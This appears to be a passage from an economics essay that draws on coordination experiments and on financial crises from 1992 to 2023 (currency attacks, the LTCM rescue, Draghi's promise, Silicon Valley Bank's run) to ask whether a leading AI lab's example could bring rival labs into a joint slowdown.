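In the Tokyo experiment, players had to choose before they could see the large speculator's move. Cheung and Friedman (2008), in *Speculative Attacks*, let players watch an attack as it happened. Groups of 4 to 11 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played in 90-second periods and could join or leave the attack at any time. Players gave up their steady earnings while attacking, but everyone attacking when the peg broke received a bonus. The number of attackers needed to break the peg started above the group's size and then fell. In some periods, one player counted as three or five attackers. When the screen displayed the size of the attack, the others could see it jump as that player joined.

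Attacks succeeded in 233 of the 344 periods in which success was possible. When all players were equal, success depended heavily on what they could see. By the time an attack needed only three quarters of the group, it had succeeded in over 70% of periods if players could see both the number needed and the number attacking, but in only about 20% if they could see neither. When an attack needed 95% of the group, the success rate was below 10% whatever players could see.

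Players were also much more likely to join an attack that was nearly complete. When both numbers were visible, a waiting player had about a 12% chance of joining in any half-second if joining would complete the attack. The chance fell to 8% if the attack would still need one more player after that, and below 1% if it would need seven more.

Cheung and Friedman found that adding a large player shortened the time to a successful attack by almost 30%. Making that player count as five players instead of three, or giving it better information, had no significant further effect. Displaying the size of the attack helped less when a large player was present, perhaps because the display and the large player each gave small players a reason to expect success.

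They also concluded that large players tended to attack later than small ones, although in theory a large player should move first. After a large player joined, the attack still needed 3.7 more ordinary players on average, compared with 5.3 after an ordinary player joined. But a large player's joining itself reduces the number still needed by three to five, so the lower average doesn't show that large players waited longer. Waiting would have made sense, since early attackers gave up earnings until the others joined.

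### Leading by example when everyone must follow

A joint slowdown might fail if even one lab kept racing. Economists study this extreme case with the weakest-link game, in which the result for the whole group depends on its lowest contributor. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, had 108 participants at the University of Kent play it for ten rounds at a time. Each player chose a number from 1 to 7 and earned

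0.6 + 0.2 × (the group's lowest number) − 0.1 × (the player's own number).

Each player earns 1.3 if everyone chooses 7 and 0.7 if everyone chooses 1. If three players choose 7 and one chooses 1, the three earn only 0.1 each and the fourth earns 0.7. The fourth player would have earned more by also choosing 7, so the problem is one of trust rather than free-riding.

Choosing one number higher costs a player 0.1 and earns 0.2 if the group's minimum rises too, so it is worthwhile only if there is at least an even chance that all the others will go that high. In a group of four whose members decide independently, each of the other three must be about 79% likely to do so. If one member has already publicly chosen 7, each of the remaining two needs to be only about 71% likely. A leader's example therefore makes following less risky, but a follower still needs considerable confidence in the rest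 of the group.

Cartwright and colleagues compared groups without a leader with groups in which one player chose first and the others saw the choice. After a leader chose 7, followers chose 5.5 on average. Without a leader, players averaged 3.0 in groups of four and 4.2 in groups of three. Players in groups of three, like followers, were unsure about only two other people's choices. Followers still chose higher numbers, so the leader's example seems to have encouraged them as well as removing one source of doubt. Leaders may have chosen 7 more often in groups that were already doing well, but followers also chose higher numbers in the first round, before the groups had any history (5.2, against 4.3 in groups of three). Followers averaged more than the groups of three only when the leader chose 6 or 7.

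Leadership could also help a failed group recover. Among groups whose minimum had fallen to 1, the minimum later rose to at least 5 in 12 of the 37 with leaders and in none of the 26 without. In all 12 recoveries, a leader had chosen 6 or 7. The other 25 groups with leaders didn't recover to that level, even though a leader in some of them chose 7 several times.

Leadership didn't work more often mainly because leaders too rarely set a good example. They chose 7 in about a third of rounds and 1 in about a quarter. Choosing 1 guaranteed them 0.70. Choosing 7 earned an average of 0.64 for leaders picked at random and 0.82 for volunteers, while their followers earned 0.81 and 0.95. In the University of Kent's *Workplace leaders need to set good example to inspire others* (2013), Cartwright said that leaders who work hard and are then let down have "lost on two counts", and recommended rewarding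 leaders for their own performance. Volunteers led no better than leaders picked at random, possibly because people who believed in leading by example preferred to let someone else go first.

### Messages compared with payments

Paying followers more is another way to reduce their risk. Brandts and Cooper (2007), in *It's What You Say, Not What You Pay*, compared this with talking to them. In an earlier version of the paper, Brandts and Cooper (2005) described 86 experimental firms in Cleveland and Barcelona, each with four employees playing a weakest-link game. Employees chose an effort level from 0 to 40 and received a bonus that depended on the lowest effort in the firm. The bonus was low for the first ten rounds, and by the tenth the lowest effort was zero in 77 of the 86 firms.

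In most firms, a human manager then took over for 20 rounds. Managers earned more when the lowest effort rose, and all could change the bonus. Some could also send messages to their employees, and some of those could receive replies. The table shows the average lowest effort in those 20 rounds.

| What the manager could do | Cleveland | Barcelona |
|---|---|---|
| Change the bonus only | 5.1 (10 firms) | 3.5 (18 firms) |
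| Also send messages | 15.4 (20 firms) | 4.9 (7 firms) |
| Also receive replies | 28.0 (6 firms) | 16.9 (15 firms) |

Average bonuses were similar throughout, so messages account for most of the improvement. One-way messages did little in Barcelona, where managers wrote in a different style and criticised their employees more often. Replies helped mainly because employees used them to advise their managers, sometimes simply telling them to send more messages.

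The most effective messages were simple. Asking for more effort, ideally a specific level, raised a manager's profit in that round by an estimated 33%, and pointing out the benefits to employees raised it by 19%. Raising the bonus by one point slightly reduced profit, because the extra pay cost more than the extra effort earned. The managers chose their own words, so these percentages are less reliable than the comparison between treatments.

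The game's payoffs help explain why raising the bonus did so little. With the lowest bonus, the first step up from zero was worthwhile only if an employee thought each of the three others was at least 94% likely to take it too. Even a bonus of 14, close to the maximum, only reduced this to 71%. A message that reached everyone at once worked even though it was non-binding and didn't change the payoffs. It gave employees a reason to expect the others to move, and it specified how far.

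However, these managers did not play the effort game themselves and had nothing to gain from one employee beating another, so they resemble a government or an industry body more than a leading lab.

### How far the results apply to AI labs

Participants in these experiments typically earned the equivalent of $10 to $30, while a frontier lab that slowed down could lose billions. In the theory, the cost of joining matters relative to the reward, so small stakes alone do not invalidate the results. But a lab might not survive trusting the wrong people, so labs may need more confidence than the participants did before they follow anyone.

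A bigger problem is that students knew exactly what each outcome would pay, while labs disagree about how dangerous their models are and what a slowdown would achieve. Brandts and Cooper (2022), in *Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination*, noted that the coordination games economists usually study involve neither private information nor opposed interests, but labs have both. Unlike a laggard in the weakest-link game, a lab that kept racing might gain at its rivals' expense, so the experiments probably overstate how readily labs would follow a leader.

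Students could also try again within minutes, and groups that recovered from failure had up to ten rounds to do so. Labs need far longer to check on each other, so they would probably get fewer attempts.

Other differences favour the labs. They can negotiate, sign contracts and let outsiders inspect them, whereas most of the students could not communicate at all. The Kent players saw only the leader's choice and the group's lowest number, and Cartwright and colleagues noted that groups coordinate more easily when everyone can see all the choices. The small number of frontier labs should also help. In an earlier experiment cited by Cartwright and colleagues, a leader's prepared speech worked in pairs but not in groups of ten.

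In *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, Heinemann (2024) found that when players were unequal, the global-game solution predicted their choices less well than a simpler rule, in which each player assumes that the share of others who will move is equally likely to be anything from none to all. Labs also differ in size, so the critical states calculated earlier from each lab's computing power are only a rough guide.

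The general patterns in these experiments are more likely to hold for AI labs than the exact numbers. A visible, costly first move encourages others to follow, especially when only a few more participants are needed, though the leader may have to repeat it before they do. A leading lab's example is therefore more likely to bring about a slowdown that can succeed if most labs join than one that requires all of them.

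## Currency attacks: sterling in 1992 and Hong Kong in 1998

In real currency attacks, unlike those in the laboratory, traders can only guess how long a central bank will resist. In September 1992, speculators forced the pound out of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), and George Soros became famous for betting against the pound. In August 1998, hedge funds, lightly regulated investment funds that often trade with borrowed money, bet heavily against the Hong Kong dollar, but its peg survived. In both cases, people accused large traders of leading the rest of the market to join the attack.

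### How the pound fell

Members of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM) promised to keep their currencies within set ranges of one another. According to *Britain's Last Currency Crisis* (Naef, 2022), Britain had joined reluctantly, mainly to help control inflation. When the pound came under pressure in 1992, higher interest rates would have made it more attractive to hold. But the government held off raising them because that would have angered homeowners with mortgages, who had helped elect it.

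On Monday 14 September, Italy devalued the lira by 7%, which reminded traders that ERM rates could change. Selling pressure moved to the pound immediately, according to GlobalCapital's *Old Money*. The next evening, reports spread that Helmut Schlesinger, president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, thought "a more comprehensive realignment" of currencies was needed. doc.surf's *Black Wednesday* traces the remark to a *Wall Street Journal* interview that the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* had reported. The remark mattered because the Bundesbank could create as many marks as the pound's defence required, and its president now seemed to think the pound's rate was wrong.

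The pound traded below its ERM floor overnight, according to a Bank of England dealers' report cited in *Britain's Last Currency Crisis*. On Wednesday 16 September, the government announced that interest rates would rise from 10% to 12%, and then to 15%, while the Bank of England used its foreign currency to buy pounds. The selling continued, and Britain left the ERM. Outside the Treasury that evening, Norman Lamont, the finance minister, called it "an extremely difficult and turbulent day" (Halligan, 2017).

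Estimates of what the Bank spent differ, probably because they cover different periods. Naef gives $22 billion and GlobalCapital $28 billion, while The Herald reported that the Bank sold almost $40 billion of foreign currency during August and September. The Bank received pounds in exchange, so most of this was not lost. HM Treasury's *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered* (2005) put the loss at £3.3 billion. According to Central Banking's *Cost of UK's fight to stay in ERM*, the Treasury compared the later value of the reserves with what they would have been worth without the intervention.

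### Whether Soros caused the fall

Soros told *The Times* that October that his Quantum Fund's position had been worth almost $10 billion. That is 25% to 45% of what the Bank spent, depending on the estimate. The fund's λ was probably smaller, because the market could have sold more pounds than the Bank bought. But the bet was huge for the fund. Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini (2002), in *The Role of Large Players in Currency Crises*, cite research showing that the bet can explain the whole of the fund's 25% gain that September. If the pound lost about a tenth of its value, a gain that size required a bet of about two and a half times the fund's net assets.

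Most other traders could not see this position before they sold. The fund did not publish its trades, and Soros's part in the crisis became widely known only in October. Banks that handled the fund's orders would have known something, and rumours may have spread further. But everyone in the market had heard about the lira and Schlesinger's remark, which gave traders good reasons to sell on 16 September even if they knew nothing about Soros.

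The peg was also weak before the attack. Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini note that economists generally agree the pound was overvalued and needed to fall for British exports to become competitive again. In *Imported or Home Grown?*, Eichengreen and Naef used daily data from 14 European countries to measure the pressure on each currency. They found that this pressure started building well before Denmark's June 1992 referendum on the Maastricht Treaty.

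Betting against the pound was cheap, too. A speculator who borrowed pounds for a month at 10% a year paid about 0.8% in interest. If the speculator expected the pound to fall by 10%, the ratio of cost to reward, t, was about 0.08. In the model, small traders alone would then break any peg with θ up to 0.92, and even the largest and best-informed trader could raise that limit only to 1. Raising interest rates to 15% increases t to 0.125 and lowers the small traders' limit only to 0.875. These rough figures suggest why the rate rises failed and why the attack didn't need a leader.

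As Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini summarise it, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) study *Hedge Funds and Financial Market Dynamics* (Jansen, Mathieson and colleagues, 1998) found some evidence that hedge funds led the market and helped bring on the ERM crisis, but also that they were responding to economic weaknesses. Soros may therefore have hastened the pound's fall, but there is little reason to think that the pound would not have fallen without him.

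Documents described by Chapman (2018), in *How John Major and Norman Lamont hid the cost*, show that the government disguised how much the Bank was doing to support the pound. Traders therefore had to estimate how much resistance was left, and they could easily reach different answers. This uncertainty fits global games better than the older models in which everybody knows the fundamentals.

The same problem of cause and effect arises with AI labs. If rivals speed up after a leading lab releases a powerful model, the release may have persuaded them to. But they may also have been responding to the same technical progress or investors as the leading lab, and might have sped up without the release.

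### A bet that could pay off either way

Hong Kong fixed its currency at 7.8 to the US dollar through a currency board, which exchanged local money for US dollars on demand. When speculators sold Hong Kong dollars, the supply of local money shrank and short-term interest rates rose automatically. The higher rates made the peg expensive to attack but left the rest of the economy exposed to the attack's effects.

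The fullest account of what followed is the *Report of the Working Group on Highly Leveraged Institutions* (2000), produced for the Financial Stability Forum, an international group of financial regulators and central banks. It describes Hong Kong's economy as fundamentally sound, with strong banks. But during the Asian crisis, property prices fell about 60% from their peak, and output shrank by 6.9% in the year to the third quarter of 1998.

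According to the Hong Kong authorities, hedge funds exploited the currency board with a "double play". They first borrowed Hong Kong dollars for long enough that a jump in short-term rates would not hurt them. They then bet on a fall in share prices, partly through futures contracts on the Hang Seng, Hong Kong's main share index. Finally, they sold Hong Kong dollars. If the peg broke, they would profit from the fall in the currency. If it held, interest rates would rise and share prices would fall, so they would profit from their bet against shares.

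A small change to the model shows why this was dangerous. Suppose that attackers who have also bet against shares earn an extra s when the peg holds. They then attack if they think the probability of success is at least

p = (t − s)/(1 − s).

With only small traders in the market, the critical state is 1 − p. When t is 0.4, a bet on shares that earns s = 0.2 raises the critical state from 0.6 to 0.75. Once s reaches t, attacking is worthwhile even if the peg is certain to hold, so traders can ignore what the others do.

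Market participants told the Financial Stability Forum's researchers that hedge funds and similar traders may have bet more than $10 billion against the Hong Kong dollar, or about 6% of Hong Kong's annual output. In early August 1998, four hedge funds held positions equivalent to around 40% of all outstanding Hang Seng futures contracts.

It is harder to establish that they were carrying out a double play, and some market participants doubted it. Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini pointed out that a deep recession gave any sensible investor reason to sell both the currency and the shares, so the same trades could have been either manipulation or ordinary caution. They also checked whether the values of four large hedge funds rose when interest rates rose and when share prices fell, as would be expected in a double play. Only the Jaguar Fund fitted both patterns. Soros's Quantum Fund showed no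 significant link with either interest rates or share prices.

### The authorities buy shares

Donald Tsang, Hong Kong's financial secretary, called the attack "a contrived game with clearly destructive goals in mind". The usual defence would have been to let interest rates rise, but higher rates would have made the speculators' bet against shares profitable. Between 14 and 28 August, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority therefore let rates rise and bought about $15 billion of shares and futures. This was roughly 7% of the stock market's value and 30% of the shares available for trading.

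The authorities made the purchases to reduce s in the formula above, and if possible to make it negative. If the bet on shares loses 0.2 when the peg holds, the critical state falls to 0.5, compared with 0.6 when nobody bets on shares. The purchases changed what the attackers would earn if the peg held, so the authorities did not have to convince thousands of small traders that it was sound.

Two of the hedge funds substantially increased their futures positions while the authorities were buying, and by the end of August four funds held 49% of the market. But the peg held, the pressure eased from early September, and the funds closed most of their positions in late September and October.

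Michael Dooley, an economist who discussed the work of Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini at a conference, argued that the biggest speculator in a currency market is usually the central bank. Another discussant, Jaume Ventura, analysed what happens when large players want opposite outcomes. In Ventura's comment, some investors profit if the peg breaks and the rest profit if it holds. A share α of the market's resources belongs to the first group, and one large player in each group controls a share λ of that group's resources. Everyone knows θ. The outcome is then uncertain only if θ lies between

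λα and 1 − λ(1 − α).

Suppose the two groups are equally rich and each large player controls half of its group's resources. The peg always breaks when θ is below 0.25, because the large attacker can break it alone. It always holds when θ is above 0.75, because the attack cannot succeed without the large defender's money. Without any large players, the outcome would be uncertain for every θ between 0 and 1. A large defender can protect a fairly strong peg from panic, but it cannot save a very weak one. The Bank of England was also a large defender, but its currency was overvalued.

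Events outside Hong Kong make the effect of the share purchases hard to measure. Russia defaulted on part of its debt on 17 August, and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed in September. Banks then cut their lending to hedge funds, which had to close positions around the world. The Australian dollar, which the funds had also been selling, recovered sharply in late September and early October, although Australia's authorities had not bought shares. The purchases probably helped Hong Kong hold out until the funds ran short of credit, but it is unclear whether they would have been enough if banks had kept lending.

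### Leaders or followers

Much of the argument over hedge funds began with the collapse of the Thai baht in July 1997. The IMF's 1998 study concluded that hedge funds had been "at the rear of the herd of investors rather than in the lead".

Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini thought the IMF's own figures supported the opposite conclusion. Hedge funds had bet about $7 billion against the baht, starting in February and making most of these bets by May, two months before the peg broke. The central bank had committed to sell a total of $28 billion for baht at later dates, so other traders had bet about three times as much as the hedge funds. The funds could have encouraged these traders to sell, but the timing alone doesn't prove that they did. Corsetti had some stake in the answer because he had helped develop the theory that large traders make others more aggressive.

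The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Impact of Hedge Funds on Financial Markets* (1999) made a different objection. Even if the funds had arrived last, they had sold an amount equal to almost 5% of Thailand's annual output in a market already under intense pressure, which could have triggered the baht's collapse. Similarly, players in Cheung and Friedman's experiment were most willing to join an attack when their joining would complete it. Late arrivals can therefore have a decisive effect, though they can't have led the others.

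The IMF's study covered Asia only up to late 1997, so it could not settle what happened in Hong Kong in 1998. The Financial Stability Forum's researchers looked at six economies in 1998 and agreed that large, concentrated positions can materially influence a market. But some thought hedge funds had made matters worse in several of the six, while others thought the evidence was too weak and that such effects fade quickly when an economy is strong. The group relied heavily on interviews because it had little data on who had sold what, and it could not know what would have happened without the hedge funds.

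Statistical studies used better data but covered a narrower question. In *The Big Players in the Foreign Exchange Market*, Wei and Kim (1997) used official US records of large traders' currency positions. Large positions helped predict how much exchange rates would fluctuate, but the currencies that large traders bought did not consistently rise afterwards. Wei and Kim took this as evidence that large traders traded on noise rather than superior information.

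Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini extended the data to June 2000 and got similar results. Large traders tended to hold more of a currency when it was already strong, but over the following twelve weeks the pound, the yen and the Swiss franc tended to move against them. The economist Aaron Tornell objected that a link between large traders' positions and exchange rates would support the theory only if small traders' positions showed no such link.

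These data are also of little use for studying Soros or Hong Kong. They begin in 1994, cover only major currencies, and combine all the large traders into one total. In 1996, 29 of the 36 institutions that had to report were commercial banks, so a single influential hedge fund could easily go unnoticed in the total.

### Which predictions the episodes can test

The model's main prediction is that a large trader makes small ones more willing to attack. The best evidence for this comes from Australia in 1998. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, hedge funds quietly bet A$10–15 billion against the Australian dollar and then let other traders know that they were about to attack it. Exporters, who had helped support the currency by buying it whenever it fell, stopped buying, and some started to sell. The Financial Stability Forum's researchers heard the same account from market participants.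 Falling commodity prices also gave exporters reason to expect a weaker currency, and the Reserve Bank was not a neutral source, since it had spent reserves resisting the fall. Still, small players seem to have changed sides after hearing about large ones.

In Hong Kong, many small players did not follow. Households kept about 57% of their bank deposits in local currency throughout the attack, and many companies took advantage of the high interest rates because they expected the peg to hold. This fits the model if they thought the peg was strong. But nobody can observe θ directly, so the model can explain almost any outcome afterwards with a suitable value of θ. For the same reason, the episodes cannot test whether the formulas give the correct critical state.

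The model also predicts that a large trader has more influence when it moves first and others can see it. Sterling is a poor test, because few could see Soros's position. By 1998, traders were watching hedge funds closely. The Reserve Bank of Australia reported that the events of 1992 had given the funds enormous standing, that many traders copied them, and that banks told favoured clients about the funds' daily trades. The funds divided their orders among several banks to make copying harder, because they wanted others to follow only after they had finished building their positions.

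The episodes also provide no way to separate the effect of a large trader's size from that of the quality of its information, because successful funds attracted more money as their reputations grew. The model assumes that small traders know exactly how good the large trader's information is, but in 1998 they had to judge it from a reputation that rested largely on one famous success. Wei and Kim's results suggest that large traders in general did not deserve such confidence. Rivals may similarly follow a leading AI lab because its earlier decisions succeeded, even if it knows little more than they do about what to do next. But unlike the hedge funds, which hid their first moves, a lab that wants others to slow down with it has good reason to reveal its first move and let rivals check it.

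## Reassurance in financial crises: LTCM in 1998, the ECB in 2012 and Silicon Valley Bank in 2023

A defender that acts in public can frighten the people it wants to calm. In a run, each creditor will leave its money in place if enough others do, but otherwise wants to withdraw first. Here the joint move is the run, θ is the share of creditors who must withdraw for the institution to fail, and the defender tries to persuade them to stay. A leading AI lab would face a similar task if it wanted to stop its rivals from abandoning their existing restraint.

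Creditors of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) prevented a run in 1998, and the European Central Bank (ECB) stopped one in 2012. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a plan to strengthen its finances and failed two days later.

### How LTCM's creditors agreed on a rescue

LTCM had borrowed heavily to bet that gaps between interest rates would narrow. Instead, the gaps widened after Russia defaulted in August 1998, and the fund lost 44% of its value that month, according to Fleming and Liu's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*. By 23 September it had about $600 million of capital left to support positions of more than $80 billion, Raghavan and Pacelle (1998) reported in *A Hedge Fund Falters, So the Fed Persuades Big Banks*.

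More than 75 firms had lent to LTCM or traded with it. McDonough (1998), the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told Congress that firms that could end their contracts with LTCM at existing prices would lose little, but if many rushed to do so at once, they would drive prices against themselves and might lose several billion dollars.

LTCM's partners showed New York Fed officials their positions on Sunday 20 September. On Tuesday, the New York Fed brought together the three firms it thought knew most about the fund: Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan. The Swiss bank UBS soon joined them. The firms considered taking over the fund's bond positions or its share positions, found neither option feasible, and prepared a joint investment as a last resort. On Wednesday evening, 14 firms agreed to invest about $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund.

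*Responses to Questions Concerning Long-Term Capital Management and Related Events* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists the contributions to the fund's rescue. Eleven firms paid about $300 million each, Société Générale paid $125 million, and Lehman Brothers and Paribas paid $100 million each. Bear Stearns and Crédit Agricole took part in the talks but declined to pay.

### What a convener without money supplied

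The New York Fed put in no money and guaranteed nothing, but it had information that no single creditor had. McDonough said LTCM's positions were much larger than people in the market imagined, and each firm could see only its own dealings with the fund. The meetings also gave the creditors common knowledge of the danger, since each saw the others hear about it. In this way the meetings worked much like the "town hall" announcements that Morris and Shin recommended, but for a group small enough to negotiate.

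Members of the consortium told the GAO that the New York Fed had acted as an "honest broker". They needed one because they were also competitors. Goldman Sachs was helping to plan the joint rescue while taking part in Warren Buffett's rival $4 billion bid for the fund. McDonough suspended the talks on Wednesday morning to let LTCM consider that bid. When it lapsed, he told the creditors that the bid had "structural" problems, according to Fortune's *A House Built On Sand* (1998). One chief executive told the magazine that the creditors would probably have refused rudely if LTCM had simply disliked Buffett's terms. The creditors' beliefs about their alternatives therefore depended partly on how McDonough, as convener, described them.

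The New York Fed also had power over many of the firms. At least ten of the 14 had mergers or other business that needed the Federal Reserve's approval, then or later. Greenspan (1998), in *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management*, told Congress that officials had not pressured anyone. The GAO found no evidence of direct pressure, but thought that a call from the New York Fed may have been pressure enough. A convener without that power might have achieved less.

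New York Fed officials told the GAO that the creditors probably could not have worked together without the Fed. The officials were judging their own work, but a later case supports their view. In June 2007, the managers of two Bear Stearns hedge funds met their lenders and asked them to be patient while the funds sold assets. CNNMoney's *The rise and fall of Jimmy Cayne* (2008) reports that Merrill Lynch seized $850 million of collateral the next day and that other lenders soon followed. The lenders had all heard the same plea at once, but it came from the borrower, and nothing stopped any of them from pulling out before the others.

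### Why two refusals did not break the deal

Merrill Lynch's original proposal asked each firm for about $250 million. Sixteen firms paying that amount would have raised $4 billion. The target was about $3.5 billion, so the plan needed 14 full contributions, and θ was 14/16, or about 0.88.

The first pledges totaled only about $3 billion, according to Raghavan and Pacelle, because some firms offered about $100 million and others nothing. The group pressed the holdouts, with little success. The biggest contributors then added $50 million each, bringing their contributions to $300 million per firm. Twelve contributions of that size would have met the target, which lowered θ to 0.75. Eleven full contributions and three smaller ones met it.

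Bear Stearns and Crédit Agricole were free-riding, since they benefited from an orderly sale of LTCM's positions without paying for it. The others still found it worthwhile to pay. Greenspan explained that they had calculated their claims on the fund would be worth more if it avoided a hurried sale. They also received most of the fund and control over how it was run, which the holdouts did not. They had recovered their full investment by the end of 1999.

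Ten years later, the New York Fed gathered the heads of Wall Street's banks again to save Lehman Brothers. CNNMoney's *Three days that shook the world* (2008) reports that the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, ruled out public money and gave the banks 48 hours to find a private solution. The banks were willing to finance part of a rescue, but the plan also needed Barclays to buy the rest of the firm. Barclays needed a shareholder vote before it could guarantee Lehman's debts, and British regulators would not waive that requirement. No other buyer could replace Barclays, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008.

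One refusal is harmless when the other participants can make up for it. LTCM's creditors could replace a missing $250 million with money from someone else. AI labs may find it harder to make up for a lab that refuses to slow down, because its rivals cannot cancel out the danger by slowing down twice as much.

### Draghi's promise and the programme nobody used

By July 2012, investors feared that Spain and Italy might default or leave the euro. The fear was partly self-fulfilling, because it pushed up the interest rates these governments had to pay, which made them more likely to run out of money. Just before ECB president Mario Draghi spoke in London on 26 July, the interest rate investors demanded for holding Spain's ten-year bonds had reached a record 7.6%. People generally considered anything above 7% unsustainable, according to BBC News' *ECB will act to save euro, says Mario Draghi*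 (2012).

In *Verbatim of the remarks at the Global Investment Conference*, ECB president Mario Draghi (2012) promised that the bank would, within its mandate, do "whatever it takes to preserve the euro", and added: "And believe me, it will be enough." Milliken and Zaharia (2012) reported that Spain and Italy had been asking for such help for months. Spain's bond yield fell to 7% on the day of the speech.

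The relief was fragile at first. On 2 August, Draghi outlined a plan to buy government bonds but announced no immediate purchases, and Spain's yield went back above 7%. On 6 September, the ECB published the details of the plan, called Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT). The ECB could buy bonds with one to three years left to run, with no preset limit on the amount. A country would qualify only if it accepted a European rescue programme and its conditions. No country applied, so the ECB never bought a bond under OMT.

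Ten-year yields fell anyway. ECB monthly averages show a drop between July and December from about 6.8% to 5.3% in Spain and from about 6.0% to 4.5% in Italy. Other events could have contributed, including the launch of a permanent European rescue fund that autumn. To isolate the ECB's effect, Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza, in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements*, examined how yields moved around the announcements and accounted for other economic news. They estimated that the announcements lowered Spanish and Italian two-year yields by about two percentage points and left German and French yields unchanged. A general improvement in Europe's prospects would not easily explain that difference. Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Vissing-Jorgensen (2018), in *ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases*, also found that yields in the weaker countries fell considerably in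 response to the ECB's bond-buying announcements.

Investors had good reason to believe Draghi because the ECB can create as many euros as it needs. Britain, by contrast, had to defend the pound in 1992 with a limited stock of foreign currency and interest-rate rises that failed within a day. In the model, a defender who can buy every bond on offer raises θ above 1, so the attack fails even if everyone joins it, and investors no longer need to guess what others will do.

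The ECB also had a strong interest in keeping its promise, since it would hardly survive the end of the euro. Draghi gave the promise a legal justification in the same speech, arguing that very high government yields could interfere with monetary policy. The next day, the leaders of Germany and France said that they too would do everything to protect the euro area. Breaking the promise would have been ruinous, which gave investors reason to believe it, and if they did, the ECB would have to do little to keep it.

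Jens Weidmann, the Bundesbank's president, opposed OMT, and Germany's constitutional court doubted that it was legal until the European Court of Justice approved it in 2015. Nobody knows how much the ECB would have bought, because yields fell and it never had to decide.

### How Silicon Valley Bank's plan started a run

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that invested in them. It had put much of their deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023, its parent company, SVB Financial Group (2023), announced that it had sold about $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of about $1.8 billion and would raise $2.25 billion by selling shares.

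The new capital would have more than covered the loss. But customers who had never studied the bank's accounts learned that it had lost $1.8 billion and needed money, and they knew that other customers were learning it too. The bank's president also told investors that deposits were lower than forecast, in a letter quoted in the California State Assembly's briefing on the failure.

The timing was also poor, because Silvergate, a bank that lent to cryptocurrency businesses, had said only hours earlier that it was closing down (Reuters, 2023). In testimony reported by Fortune in May 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, blamed the run on rumours that linked the two banks. On 9 March, the parent company's shares had their largest fall on record (Bloomberg News, *SVB Drops Most on Record as Startup Clients Face Cash Crunch*, 2023), which made investors' reaction visible even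 to people who had missed the announcement.

California's financial regulator, DFPI (2023), found that Silicon Valley Bank's customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion within eight hours that day, roughly a quarter of all deposits. The bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, but regulators closed it that morning. By comparison, Washington Mutual's customers withdrew about $19 billion over 16 days before it failed in 2008, according to the Federal Reserve's review.

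The regulators disagreed about how much of Silicon Valley Bank's failure was due to panic. DFPI's *Order Taking Possession of Property and Business* (2023) described the bank as financially sound until 9 March. The Federal Reserve called it "a highly vulnerable firm" that had repeatedly failed its own tests for surviving large withdrawals. The Federal Reserve's view is more convincing, because most of the deposits were above the limit for federal insurance and the losses on the bonds were real. However, the bank had had these weaknesses for months, so they don't explain why the run happened on 9 March.

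Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, used records of payments between banks to identify runs on 22 banks in March 2023, mostly by a small number of large depositors. Weak banks were more likely to suffer a run, but many equally weak banks did not. Banks with publicly traded shares suffered a disproportionate number of the runs, which suggests that depositors used falling share prices as a cue. The banks that survived a run replaced the lost deposits mainly by borrowing. Silicon Valley Bank was poorly prepared to do this, since it hadn't tested its access in 2022 to the Federal Reserve's emergency loans.

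### How a costly defence can trap the defender

A costly signal usually makes its sender more credible, but in a crisis people also ask why the sender needed to send it. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) analyses this problem by adding a central bank to the currency game. The central bank knows θ and moves first. It can leave interest rates alone or raise them, which makes attacking more expensive but is also costly for the bank. Traders see the interest rate, combine it with their private readings of θ, and decide whether to attack. A peg that survives is worth θ to the central bank, minus the share of traders who attacked it, and a peg that breaks is worth nothing.

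If the central bank could not change interest rates, there would be one equilibrium, with the usual critical state of 1 − t. When it can, its choice gives traders information about θ. It won't raise rates if θ is very low, because the defence would cost more than the peg is worth, and it doesn't need to if θ is very high, because few traders will attack. Traders can therefore infer from a rate rise that θ is somewhere in between, and they may treat the rise as a reason either to stop attacking or to continue.

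Suppose traders will stop only if they see a defence that costs the central bank C, where C is no more than 1 − t. The weakest central bank willing to pay is the one whose peg is worth exactly C, so the critical state falls from 1 − t to C. The strongest central bank willing to pay is the one that would otherwise face an attack by a share C of traders. Its θ is

C + σ[F⁻¹(1 − tC/(1 − t)) − F⁻¹(C)],

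where F⁻¹(q) is the value that a share q of traders' errors, measured in units of σ, falls below. The table uses t = 0.4 and normally distributed errors with σ = 0.1.

| Defence that traders expect | Pegs that break | Central banks that raise rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | θ below 0.6 | None |
| One that costs 0.3 | θ below 0.3 | θ from 0.3 to 0.44 |
| One that costs 0.5 | θ below 0.5 | θ from 0.5 to 0.54 |

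Each row is an equilibrium, and there are many others, one for each defence that traders might expect. Suppose θ is 0.4. If traders expect a defence costing 0.3, the central bank mounts it and the peg survives. If they expect one costing 0.5, the peg breaks, because they would see a defence costing 0.3 as too weak and keep attacking, while the defence they expect would cost more than the peg is worth. The peg also breaks if they expect no defence, because they take any rate rise as a sign of weakness, which cancels out the higher cost of attacking. Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap, since the market's expectations determine both what the central bank must do and whether it works.

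Silicon Valley Bank's plan fits the middle range. A hopeless bank would have struggled to attract any investor, and a strong one would not have sold $21 billion of securities at a loss. Depositors could have seen the plan as a repair, but most of those who acted took it as a warning. The model explains why both readings were possible but cannot predict which depositors would choose. It also fits the case only loosely, because selling shares did not make it more expensive for depositors to withdraw.

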